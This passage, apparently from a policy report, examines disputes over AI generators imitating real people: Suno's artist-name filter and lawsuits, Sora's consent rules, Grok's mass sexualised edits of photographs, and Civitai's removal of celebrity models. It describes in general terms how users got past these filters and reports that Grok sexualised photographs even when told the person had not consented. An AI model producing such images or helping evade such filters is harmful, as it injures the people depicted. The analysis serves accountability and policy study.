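In July 2026 a Suno spokesperson said that the company had built filters that "block or prevent" the use of specific artist, song or album names as prompts. The lawyers found that Suno accepted the names of Buddy Guy, Carly Simon, Mavis Staples and The Chicks. The filter blocked the names of Taylor Swift and Tom Waits, but the lawyers could evade it.

When its filter detected an artist's name, Suno used to refuse the request, name the artist and ask the user to try again. It now tells the user that it has "replaced your prompt with similar styles you might like". For Swift, the styles are pop, country, country pop and synth-pop. When the lawyers entered the name of the salsa singer Héctor Lavoe, the software rejected the name but made a salsa song, with vocals that they say imitate his bright, slightly nasal voice.

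In September 2026 Suno released version 6, which it says it built from scratch using only licensed music from partners such as Warner, BMG and Believe. Houghton reported that the amended complaint includes new examples from this version. Prompting it with the name of Franz Nicolay, one of the new plaintiffs, produced accordion-led folk-punk. Willie Colón's name produced salsa with trombones and lyrics that contained his name, with its accent. A Suno spokesperson replied that current models convert names into general descriptions of musical characteristics.

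Both accounts could be true, because "folk-punk with accordion" is a general description that also fits Nicolay. The Colón song is harder to explain, because a service that had replaced his name with a list of styles should not have been able to sing the name. Perhaps one part of the software wrote the lyrics from the original prompt while another removed the name before the prompt reached the music model. That would be a careless design, and it would mean Suno had used his name in its product even if the music model never learned his sound.

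The lawyers conclude from the filter that Suno knew names were a problem, and such knowledge increased the damages against the agency that imitated Waits. They also say the filter proves that the model recognises the musicians. This second conclusion is much less safe, because a simple table that lists "Taylor Swift" next to "synth-pop" would produce the same message.

A company whose filter has gaps may have tried and partly failed, or may have wanted to appear to try. The lawyers believe the second, and point out that Suno pays commissions to video creators who bring in subscribers, and that at least one of them published a tutorial on getting around the restriction. The missing names also need explaining. "The Chicks" is awkward to block because "chicks" is an ordinary word, but a list of Grammy winners would have included Buddy Guy and Carly Simon, and checking prompts against such a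 list takes very little computation.

If courts treat filters as proof of guilt, companies may decide not to build them. The federal rules of evidence reduce this risk because they generally bar the use of later safety improvements to prove fault. Suno can therefore strengthen its filter now without the change counting as an admission. The rule offers less help with filters that Suno already had when the disputed songs were made.

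### Two other cases over names and voices

Three visual artists sued over names in prompts before the musicians did. In January 2023, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in San Francisco, objecting among other things that users could type an artist's name and get an image in that artist's style. In October 2023, Judge William Orrick dismissed their publicity claims because they had not alleged specific facts showing that the companies used their names to advertise or sell anything. He also found that they had not explained how typing their names would produce images similar enough for people to think the artists had made them.

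Orrick let the artists try again, but they dropped the publicity claims. They accused Midjourney of false endorsement instead, because its chief executive had publicly shared a list of about 4,700 artists whose styles its software could imitate. Orrick allowed that claim to proceed in 2024. Publishing names to promote a product is a much more familiar kind of use than accepting whatever a user types.

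Isbell's lawyers have addressed more of these points than Andersen's did. They supplied outputs for individual musicians and alleged that Suno's paid partners advertise its ability to imitate artists. But the singer named in one of the partner videos, Justin Bieber, was not among the original plaintiffs. A different dispute may provide a clearer example. According to Klein, Suno withdrew an advertisement featuring the singer Mary J. Blige after learning that she had not authorised it. Such an advertisement raises an ordinary publicity question, regardless of how Suno's model works.

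The companies that control Elvis Presley's music, name and image sued Suno in a California federal court on 6 November 2026. The companies submitted nearly 50 recorded examples, according to Henderson (2026) in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*. They claim copyright infringement and a violation of the ELVIS Act, a Tennessee law that protects performers against unauthorised imitations of their voices. They want damages, an order against further infringement, and the destruction of unauthorised copies, including those in datasets. Suno replied that it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names and songs, and that outside companies help it screen uploaded audio and lyrics.

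Because the Presley companies control rights in both the recordings and the identity, they can combine claims that Isbell's group had to separate. Their likeness claim also seems simpler. *Elvis Presley Enterprises Sues Suno Over Cloned Voice Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (Costa, 2026) describes an accusation that Suno cloned Presley's voice, so a jury could listen to the examples and decide whether it hears him. Calle plays the saxophone, so a jury would have to decide whether Latin jazz with "ad-lib sax stabs" identifies him. Presley's estate will still have to distinguish Presley himself from his style, since other singers of the 1950s used similar echo and phrasing, and impersonators have been copying him for decades.

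### Where style ends and identity begins

A workable way to draw the line is to ask how many musicians fit what the listener hears. Thousands fit "salsa", fewer fit folk-punk with an accordion, and only one fits a song about a white glove and the moonwalk. Similarly, under the Illinois definition, an attribute counts if it identifies the individual to an ordinary listener.

The musicians rely on the Vanna White ruling, under which details that mean little alone can together identify someone. Rose and colleagues concede that a blue bandana alone does not evoke a particular musician, but argue that the song, picture and description made for Snoop Dogg do so together. That may be true of Snoop Dogg, but Nicolay's claim is open to Kozinski's objection that White had gained a right over her job. If an accordion in a punk song is enough to identify Nicolay, other accordionists in punk bands could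 infringe Nicolay's rights just by playing.

A survey could help if it included the control question missing in the Tiger Woods case. Researchers could play the Waits song, without its title or picture, to people who know his records and ask who is singing. They would ask a second group the same question about a song made from the words "gravelly blues rock". If 60 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second named Waits, the name prompt would have added something that belongs to him. Similar figures for both groups would suggest that listeners recognised only a style.

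Software can partly follow this line, and converting names into style descriptions is a sensible start. A user who types "Tom Waits" and wants late-night blues gets something useful, which a refusal would not provide. But the descriptions have to stay general. Suppose 3,000 recording artists fit "blues", 400 of them also fit "gravelly male voice", 40 of those fit "junkyard percussion", and one of the 40 fits "carnival after closing time". Together the four phrases identify Waits, even though each one only describes a style. A provider could require every converted prompt to fit at least 100 artists, which in this example would allow only the first two phrases.

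The provider also has to decide which names to convert. Isbell's lawyers argue that fame shouldn't matter, because if Suno's model responds to a name, the identity is evidently valuable enough for Suno to use. A provider could test for such a response by generating fifty songs for "Guy Forsyth" and fifty for an invented name that sounds similar. If the first set is consistently blues and the second is a mixture of genres, the model responds to his name, and the name belongs on the list. The test would protect obscure musicians whom a list based on sales would miss, and the provider could rerun it for each new model.

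If the prompt names a musician, the software also needs to compare the finished song with only that musician's voice, not with all 5,000 voices that the hypothetical service described earlier had to check. If 100,000 requests a day contain a name and one comparison in a thousand gives a false match, the service would needlessly remake only about 100 songs a day.

To do this, however, the provider must keep a profile of each singer's voice, which looks far more like a voiceprint under Illinois law than Suno's tokens do. That law allows damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, and it has no general exception for companies that collect voiceprints to protect people. A careful provider would ask singers for written consent first. Only the name list would protect singers who never hear of the scheme or who refuse to give an AI company their voice.

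## Sora and Grok: how two hosted generators came to restrict likenesses

OpenAI and xAI each tightened the controls on their generators within three weeks of the first embarrassing pictures, before any court had ruled against them. The musicians suing Suno, by contrast, are still waiting for a judge to decide what a company owes the people its software can imitate. OpenAI and xAI ran their generators on their own servers, so either could have refused any request from the first day.

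On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator that turned a written description into a short, realistic clip with sound. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, could alter photographs that people had posted on X, the social network Musk also controls.

### Sora's rules for living people

OpenAI opened Sora by invitation, with a phone app for sharing videos. It set out the rules in the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), a document on the model's risks and safeguards. Users could not generate videos of public figures from text descriptions. OpenAI also meant to block videos of all other real people, except those who had consented through a feature called cameo.

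A user made a cameo by recording their own face and voice, then chose who else could put them in videos. OpenAI promised in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that people could withdraw this permission at any time. They could also see every video that used their cameo, including other users' unpublished drafts, and delete any of them.

Sora's cameo system is a better form of consent than the single recording Lovo's actors sold, because people can change their minds and see how others use their likenesses. But it controls who may use a face more than what they may use it for. A singer who lets a friend use her cameo for a birthday video also enables him to make a bank advertisement with it. She could delete the draft, but only if she noticed it. OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters" and added an optional setting that limited embarrassing scenes and major changes to a person's appearance.

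OpenAI checked for violations before and after Sora generated a video. Classifiers, which are models trained to sort content into categories, screened the prompt. Other software examined the finished video's frames and audio transcript, and a model trained on OpenAI's policies judged whether to block the video.

To measure how well this worked, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from testers who were trying to get past the safeguards. It ran them through a version of Sora without refusals and counted how many of the bad videos its filters caught and how many harmless ones they let through. The results include these:

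| Type of video | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual, using a person's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Sexual, without a person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Political persuasion that OpenAI prohibits | 95.5% | 98.7% |

Suppose a service receives 100,000 harmless requests a day that involve somebody's likeness, and 1,000 that seek sexual videos of a real person. At the rates in the first row, its filters would wrongly stop 2,400 harmless videos and let through 16 sexual ones. Real traffic would probably give different figures, because OpenAI's testers deliberately chose difficult prompts.

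The first problem was the simplest kind of violation, an inoffensive video of an actor who never agreed to be in it. None of the published rates covers this kind.

### Bryan Cranston and the actors' union

During the invitation-only period, some users generated videos with the face and voice of Bryan Cranston, the star of the television series *Breaking Bad*. Cranston told SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, and on 20 October 2025 they issued a joint statement with OpenAI and Hollywood's main talent agencies (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). In it, OpenAI expressed regret for these "unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its guardrails.

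The statement also said that OpenAI had required performers to opt in from the start. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which the company allowed celebrity deepfakes until critics complained. For living people, OpenAI's version fits the rules it published on launch day. OpenAI already had the right rule for Cranston, and it improved the software that applied it.

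A user could get around such software by leaving out Cranston's name and asking for the chemistry teacher from *Breaking Bad*, or by describing a bald man in a yellow protective suit beside a camper van in the desert. As with the Vanna White robot, the prompt would evoke him without naming him, so the filter has to recognise Cranston's face in the finished video.

At the same time, the Motion Picture Association, which represents the film studios, complained that videos infringing its members' films, shows and characters had "proliferated". A studio owns the character and the actor has rights in his own face, so one clip of Cranston as the chemistry teacher could bring complaints from both. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs SAG-AFTRA, told NPR that rightsholders could not feasibly find every use of their material (MPR News, 2025). This is a strong argument for asking permission first. Even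 Cranston, who has a union and an agent to complain to, could object only after the videos existed.

Cranston might have had a claim against OpenAI under California's judge-made right of publicity. He could have argued that OpenAI used his identity to its own advantage, because clips of famous people drew users to a new app. OpenAI could have replied that its users made the clips, that the clips advertised nothing, and that its policy forbade them. No court had to decide the question. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* describes an agreement to cooperate, and OpenAI gave up little by promising to enforce a rule it had already announced.

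### Martin Luther King Jr. and the rule for the dead

Sora treated dead public figures differently from living ones, a distinction its launch rules did not make. Users soon found that it would produce historical figures on request. In its first three weeks, according to Michigan Public (2025), fake videos showed Martin Luther King Jr. saying crude or racist things, stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from the police.

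Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice complained on behalf of his estate, and OpenAI stopped Sora users from depicting him. OpenAI and the estate announced the block late on 16 October, sixteen days after Sora's launch. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI described it as a pause while the company strengthened its guardrails for historical figures.

OpenAI said that there were "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures", but that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likenesses. It invited the representatives of other historical figures to request a block too, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*. Sora therefore refused to show living celebrities until they agreed, but showed dead ones until somebody objected. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami Law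 Review's site, noted that the company kept allowing dead celebrities after it tightened the rules in response to Cranston.

There are decent reasons to treat the dead differently. They can't record a cameo, and many have no estate to ask. Documentary makers, teachers and comedians have good reasons to depict historical figures such as Napoleon. But Crabtree-Ireland's point about living performers also applies to families. A widow who doesn't use Sora may never learn what its users have made her husband say, so she may never know to opt out.

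The King estate also had help that most families lack. Operation HOPE, an American nonprofit, says that it and its AI ethics council served as a "bridge" between the estate and OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-chairs the council.

Publicity law gave the estate some leverage. In 1982, Georgia's highest court held that a person's right of publicity survives death, in a case that King's widow and others brought against a seller of plastic busts of King. But a free clip of King in a grocery store is harder to call commercial than a bust sold as merchandise. If the estate had sued a user who made such a clip as a joke, even a tasteless one, it might well have lost on free-speech grounds.

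OpenAI's block on videos of Martin Luther King Jr. went further than a court probably would have. It stopped the insulting videos, but it also stopped a teacher who wanted to recreate a scene from the Montgomery bus boycott. The block was also easier to program than a narrower rule, because the software needs King's name and some pictures of him but doesn't have to detect whether a video is respectful, funny or for sale.

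### How the Sora app ended

People downloaded Sora more than a million times in about a week and a half, and for a while it was the top free app in Apple's store, but its popularity didn't last. MacRumors thought the new guardrails had reduced interest. That is plausible, but people also tire of new apps, and MacRumors doesn't separate the two causes.

At launch, OpenAI restricted uploads to Sora of photographs that showed realistic people. It loosened this rule in March 2026, when *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), dated 23 March, announced that users could turn pictures of family and friends into videos after attesting that the people in them had consented. These videos had stricter limits than those made from characters, and always carried a watermark when shared. But the attestation was the same kind of unchecked declaration that Consumer Reports had criticised in voice-cloning services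 a year earlier. A private person's protection now depended mostly on the honesty of whoever held the photograph, while film stars were still protected unless they opted in.

The next day OpenAI announced that it was closing the app. Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) recalled Hollywood's alarm over Sora, but Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) gave business reasons for the closure. Sora used a great deal of computing power, and OpenAI wanted to use its chips and staff for other products. The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the end date for the API.

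So the likeness disputes changed what Sora would make, and may have cost it some users, but there's no sign that they closed it.

### Grok and the photographs on X

X added Grok's image generator in December 2025. Anyone could reply to a photograph on X and ask Grok to change it, and Grok's account would post the result publicly beneath the original. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users quickly made similar pictures, often of women without their consent and sometimes of children.

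Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X in November 2026. She had posted a photograph of herself in a fur coat and a hijab, and alleges that several accounts asked Grok to sexualise it. She says Grok replied with pictures of her in bikinis and lingerie, including one without her hijab, and that when she reported the pictures, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) stresses that her allegations remain unproven.

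Three groups tried to measure how many such pictures Grok was making. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) described a count by the New York Times and another by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the British nonprofit that had earlier tested voice-cloning tools. Computer Weekly reported a smaller study by the research group AI Forensics.

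| Who counted | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were probably sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to about 8 January | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children |
| AI Forensics | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, from 25 December to 1 January | 53% of images showed people in "minimal attire" |

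Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. From that total, the newspaper estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center, using a slightly longer period and a wider definition, estimated about three million sexualised images of people of any age or sex.

The Center's figure for children, more than 23,000, is based on only 101 images in its sample. Chance alone could put the true number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in deciding who looks like a child.

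These numbers count images rather than victims. The Center counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, so a man who asked Grok to put him in swimming trunks would be in the total. The two counting methods that Conger and colleagues describe also could not detect whether a person had agreed, and one person could appear in hundreds of images. The studies do establish scale. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest websites for fake sexual videos of real people, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

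Sora users chose whether to share a finished video, but Grok's own account posted the altered photograph on a network under the same ownership, where the woman's friends and employer could see it. Suno's possible defence that a prompt is the user's act would be much weaker for Grok, because Grok itself published the image.

### What xAI restricted, and what still got through

On 8 January X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying users. This sharply cut the number of images, but paying users could still make them. On 14 January X said that nobody, including paying users, could use Grok's account to show real people in revealing clothing.

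Under a second rule, Grok would refuse to create images of real people in bikinis or similar clothing in places where such images are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. This filter follows the law unusually directly. The software has to know which places ban such images and roughly where the user is, which an internet address usually shows. Users can easily evade the filter by routing their connection through another country.

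Reporters and researchers then checked whether the limits were working:

| When | What they found |
|---|---|
| Late January 2026 | Grok's account on X mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Its separate app and website still made sexual images in private. |
| February | Grok still sexualised pictures of people after Reuters' testers told it that those people had not consented. |
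| June | Dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and of one American politician, were still available on Grok's website, according to Wired. |

Conger and colleagues reported the January findings, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also reported that the separate app could still undress people. As the leotards show, a rule that lists garments misses the ones it leaves out. A stranger who remakes a woman's body for his own amusement harms her even if he puts her in a leotard. A rule against sexualising any real person's photograph would cover both cases, but the software would have to assess the whole picture and would sometimes misclassify images of gymnasts or swimmers.

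The February test is the most damaging of the three. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) is among the reports that repeated Reuters' finding. A prompt rarely shows whether someone has consented, but here the testers stated in the request that the person had not, and Grok complied. Almost any model that can follow an instruction to change someone's clothes can also recognize a sentence saying that she objects. xAI failed to block the request even though it hosted the service, had a published rule and received a clear prompt.

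Wired's finding shows poor removal but doesn't prove that the filters were letting new pictures through, because a picture still on a website in June may date from January. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) treated the finding mainly as a failure of moderation. But Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) added that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly, which makes new pictures likely too.

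### Regulators, states and people in the photographs

The official response drew on many laws, and the authorities mostly used ones that have nothing to do with fame or advertising.

| Who acted | Law | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator | Online Safety Act 2023 | Opened an investigation on 12 January; in October it moved to deciding whether X had broken its duties |
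| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Investigation of X still open |
| Minnesota | A state ban on nudification apps and websites | In force since 1 August; xAI was challenging it in court |
| Virginia | Virginia Consumer Protection Act | The state sued on 23 November |
| Jess Asato, a British member of parliament | Misuse of private information and data protection law | She sued xAI in July |

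RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains that the British law requires platforms to protect users from illegal content, and the European law requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Neither requirement depends on whether anyone's identity had commercial value.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that X had reported on those risks three times without assessing Grok. In one of the reports, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or closely tied to it. That seems right, since Grok posts under users' photographs. She also cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of users.

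Virginia's claim resembles the one Lovo's voice actors had because Lovo's subscribers lost legal safety. The state's attorney general, Jay Jones, says that xAI and X told consumers they were protected when they weren't. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and that Oregon sued on the same day. The defendants include SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now owns both X and xAI. The company replied that such images are abhorrent and that people who try to make them should face prosecution.

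xAI had already put that view into practice. In July it sued a man whom it accused of using Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported. It also said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation cases, leading to at least 244 arrests. Those are serious numbers, and they show how much a hosted provider can learn about its users. They also raise the awkward point that the provider could have refused the same requests before making anything.

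Several people in the pictures have sued xAI. Asato's lawyers say hers is the first case to apply privacy law directly to an AI developer, according to InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026). After she publicly criticised Musk and Grok, users made fake videos of her, including one of an attacker drugging her with chloroform. She wants money and a court order forcing xAI to install lasting technical safeguards. In California, a federal judge refused to pause a proposed class action by women over sexual deepfakes or move it to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported. Three Tennessee teenagers filed another proposed class action in March.

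An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools began to apply on 2 December 2026. Vergnolle wonders whether Europe needed it, given that the Commission still hasn't finished enforcing the older Digital Services Act against X. Her impatience is understandable, but the two laws serve different purposes. Under the Digital Services Act, regulators must determine whether a very large platform managed its risks, which takes lawyers and auditors a long time. Engineers can start building to comply with a ban on a specific function from the first day, and the ban can also reach undressing apps too small to count as very large platforms.

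### What moved each company

OpenAI acted on complaints from people with influence. A famous actor complained to his union, the talent agencies joined in, and an estate with access to the chief executive asked for a block. Publicity law helped make these requests credible, but the disputes ended in joint statements, without a lawsuit.

The sequence of events suggests that government pressure led xAI to restrict Grok. *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reported that several governments had condemned the images by 6 January. X introduced its paywall two days later. Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January, some countries were moving to block Grok, and X's broader limit followed on 14 January. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change the next day but continued its investigation.

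Ofcom had not made any formal finding by then. It confirmed in *Freedom of Information request*, a reply to a member of the public, that it had issued no contravention notice to X or xAI. The threat of a penalty, or of losing a whole country's users, seems to have been enough to get the first changes. Asato, Al-Khatahtbeh and the Tennessee teenagers all sued later, so their claims can't explain what X did in January.

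xAI also had a commercial reason to hold back. X's head of product said on 6 January that traffic over four days had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, though he didn't mention the images. By the summer the costs were clearer. When SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors that the legal risks connected with Grok came to more than €460 million, according to Clubic.

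OpenAI and X both acted within three weeks, but OpenAI's changes covered more. X took eight days from Musk's bikini picture to set its first limit and fourteen to set its second, while OpenAI took sixteen days to block depictions of King and twenty to announce stronger protection for actors. OpenAI's rules applied to real people in general, in every kind of scene, whereas X's covered revealing clothing and at first applied in only one of the places where people used Grok.

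### The four requests

Sora would have refused the first test request, the bank advertisement with a named singer, because OpenAI's filters blocked public figures and music that imitated living artists. If the singer really worked for the bank, she could record a cameo and give the bank access to it, which would prove her consent more simply than a scanned contract.

The request for a "gravelly-voiced blues singer" names nobody, so the rule on living artists would apply only if the result sounded like one of them. OpenAI might also have allowed a request for "Howlin' Wolf", because he died in 1976. His family would have had to ask the company to block imitations of him.

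The two services protected private people very differently. Sora's launch rules required people to record themselves before anyone could use their face or voice. Grok users needed only a photograph that somebody had posted on X, such as a wedding picture or a child's school portrait. Publicity law would have given most of these people little help, since a stranger who undresses a neighbour in a photograph for fun usually isn't selling anything.

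A nudification ban is easier to implement in software than any of the publicity tests. The provider has to detect a real person and a sexualised result, and it can look for both in the upload and the output. It can't verify consent, but it doesn't need to if it refuses everyone. It would wrongly turn away mostly adults who want sexualised pictures of themselves, and they can take photographs instead.

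### Satire and the cost of mistakes

A blanket rule does real damage to the satirical sketch of a sitting senator. Sora's launch rules would have blocked it, because a senator is a public figure and the software made no exception for satire. The senator could have recorded a cameo and allowed comedians to use it, but satire that needs its target's permission is not worth much. The same sketch would have become possible after the senator's death, until the family objected. This is strange, because voters have the most reason to mock politicians who are still in office.

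OpenAI's caution is still understandable. A clip of a senator taking a bribe may be a joke in a comedy programme but mislead people when someone posts it without the programme's name. OpenAI avoided having to judge which clips were deceptive by refusing to depict any public figure, and it accepted that this would block jokes too.

xAI took up the cause of satire in its suit against Minnesota. The state's law lets it fine a company $500,000 each time someone unlawfully accesses or downloads an altered image that makes a person appear naked or worse. xAI says the wording is so broad that it could cover men without shirts, harmless swimwear and political jokes. Its example is a Grok picture of two well-known governors, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers.

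In September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continues. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reported that, in his view, xAI had not shown irreparable harm and the balance of harms strongly favoured the state. The court has yet to decide the free-speech argument.

The worry behind the sumo example is sound, though the example is convenient for a company with Grok's record. If a provider earns $30 a month from a subscriber, a single image with more than a 0.006 per cent chance of a $500,000 fine would cost it more, on average, than that month's subscription. A company that did this calculation would set its filter to refuse anything with bare skin and a politician's face, including the governors' wrestling match. A smaller fine for honest mistakes, with the large one kept for companies that ignore complaints,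 would leave more room for such jokes.

Published figures on Sora and Grok can't show which company struck the better balance, because OpenAI reported how many of its chosen test videos the filters handled correctly, while the studies of Grok counted what it produced. A high share of sexualised images from Grok therefore reflects what users asked for as well as how rarely it refused.

A fair comparison would send Sora and Grok the same pairs of requests. One pair might be a sketch, labelled as comedy, in which a real senator falls asleep during her own speech, and a realistic news clip in which she confesses to taking bribes. It would be a mistake to refuse the sketch or to make the fake confession. Repeating both requests with an invented senator would help show whether a refusal was about the person or just about politics. If the filters had worked perfectly, Sora's launch rules would have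 blocked every sketch as well as every fake confession, and would still have received a perfect score on a test that counted only harmful videos.

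## Civitai: what happened after models of real people were removed

A site that hosts an open-weight model can stop offering the download, but nobody can restrict a copy on a home computer the way OpenAI and xAI restricted their own services. Civitai, which opened in November 2022, was the main site for image models that imitate real people. In May 2025 it announced that it was removing all of those models.

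Civitai is a website where users share models and adapters, post the pictures they make with them, and generate pictures by spending a virtual currency called Buzz. By November 2024 it had about three million registered users and 12 to 13 million monthly visitors, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026).

### How many models there were

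Almost all of the nearly 35,000 models that Hawkins and colleagues reported came from one Civitai tag, "Celebrity", which uploaders apply to their own files. The researchers collected every model with that tag and found 34,439, four in five of them adapters.

The models were downloaded nearly 15 million times, an average of about 430 each, but the hundred most popular, 0.3 per cent of the total, accounted for nearly a tenth of the downloads. Ninety-seven of those hundred depicted women, mostly actresses and musicians. The tag also covered people few would call celebrities. More than a thousand models carried an Instagram label, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

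Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded a "Celebrity" model. Half had uploaded just one, while a single account had uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggested banning the most active uploaders, which would have been an easy way to slow the supply.

To see whom the models depicted, the researchers hand-labelled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of image model, from Civitai and Hugging Face. They left out little-used versions and relied on each model's name and description. Just over 2,000 were meant to depict a real person, 1,884 of them on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face, and 96 per cent of those depicted women. The researchers judged gender from names, but mistakes in doing so could hardly explain so large a gap.

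The supply was also growing quickly, with users adding almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models in December 2024. Flux came out that August, and by December, 44 per cent of the Flux adapters in the Civitai sample imitated real people.

Wagner and Cetinic made a second count at about the same time in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). They found that 15 per cent of Civitai's adapters were marked "person of interest" in the site's own data, which identifies them as models of real individuals.

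| | Hawkins and colleagues | Wagner and Cetinic |
|---|---|---|
| Label they relied on | "Celebrity" tag, which uploaders choose | "Person of interest" marker |
| What they counted | Models of every kind | Adapters only |
| Total | 34,439 | 33,804 |
| Latest data | December 2024 | 19 January 2025 |

The totals are within 2 per cent of each other, which is reassuring, but the two groups did not count the same files. Only 27,549 of the "Celebrity" models carried a LoRA tag, so the marker probably caught some adapters that the tag missed. The true number of real-person models on Civitai was therefore probably higher than either total. Adding the totals together would almost certainly count most of the files twice.

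Wagner and Cetinic also estimated how many different people the adapters imitated. They extracted names from the file titles, used three language models to identify each person, and kept a name only when the models' answers largely matched. This left 8,243 people. The method drops anyone the models didn't recognize, so it undercounts private individuals most. Actors were the largest group among both men and women, and adult performers came second among women. Japanese voice actors also appeared often, so the adapters imitated the faces of some performers who earn their living with their voices.

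### Paid requests and the real-person notice

Before the removal, Civitai's rules restricted images more than models. Users could not post sexual images of a real person, but they could post a model capable of making them, as long as the sample images were not sexual. Hawkins and colleagues called this a loophole. Civitai banned photorealistic depictions of minors outright, and the researchers found no models designed to make them, which suggests that the company could enforce a strict rule.

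Users could also pay each other through bounties. The buyer described what they wanted, offered some Buzz, and rewarded one or more of the entries. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. The average payment was five or six dollars. About 60 per cent of the buyers wanted an adapter, which they could keep using after the sale, rather than just a picture.

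The researchers used a language model to find requests for real people and then checked the results by hand. They confirmed 323, of which 289 targeted women. On some of these pages Civitai displayed a notice, which limited users to work-safe images and non-commercial use and told the person depicted how to ask for the request's removal. The notice appeared unevenly:

| Type of request | Number | Share with the notice |
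|---|---|---|
| Work-safe | 299 | 85.6% |
| Adult | 24 | 58.3% |

Civitai therefore omitted the notice most often when the person had the most reason to object. The second rate is based on only 24 requests, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 76 per cent, but even 76 per cent is below the rate for work-safe requests.

The notice's request for non-commercial use also fitted badly with the scheme, since it appeared on a page where one user was offering to pay another for an imitation of an actress. Her lawyer could argue that the seller had already used her identity commercially, whatever the buyer did next.

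In three requests the buyer claimed to be the person in the pictures. In a fourth, other users questioned whether the request was ethical, and the buyer replied that the pictures showed their wife. Civitai had no procedure for asking her. The tick boxes on voice-cloning services have the same weakness.

In August 2024 Civitai banned all bounties for real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests persisted, so announcing the ban had not been enough. Their data end four months before the site-wide removal and therefore can't show whether Civitai enforced the later rule any better.

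### Why Civitai removed the models

Civitai began restricting content depicting real people a month before removing it. In April 2025, 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that the site, under pressure from the companies that process card payments, was making such content harder to find and stopping people from earning money with it. In May, 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site had still lost its card processor and would stop taking card payments on 23 May.

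Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), a removal notice dated 22 May, applied to "any depiction of a real person, regardless of context or rating", whether or not the person was famous. It covered models and images, including fan art of Indiana Jones that looked like Harrison Ford. Uploaders could retrieve their files for a short time before Civitai deleted them.

Civitai gave two reasons. It called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish the work that week. It also said regulation was getting stricter, citing the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed on 19 May, and the European Union's AI Act.

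The American law did not require anything so broad. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2025), in *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images*, explain that the law punishes people who knowingly publish intimate images without consent, or deepfakes meant to cause harm, and that it makes platforms set up a process for removing such material when someone reports it. The law concerns published images, so a work-safe adapter of Harrison Ford was not an obvious target, and the takedown duty did not begin until May 2026. The EU act's rules on deepfakes mostly concern labelling.

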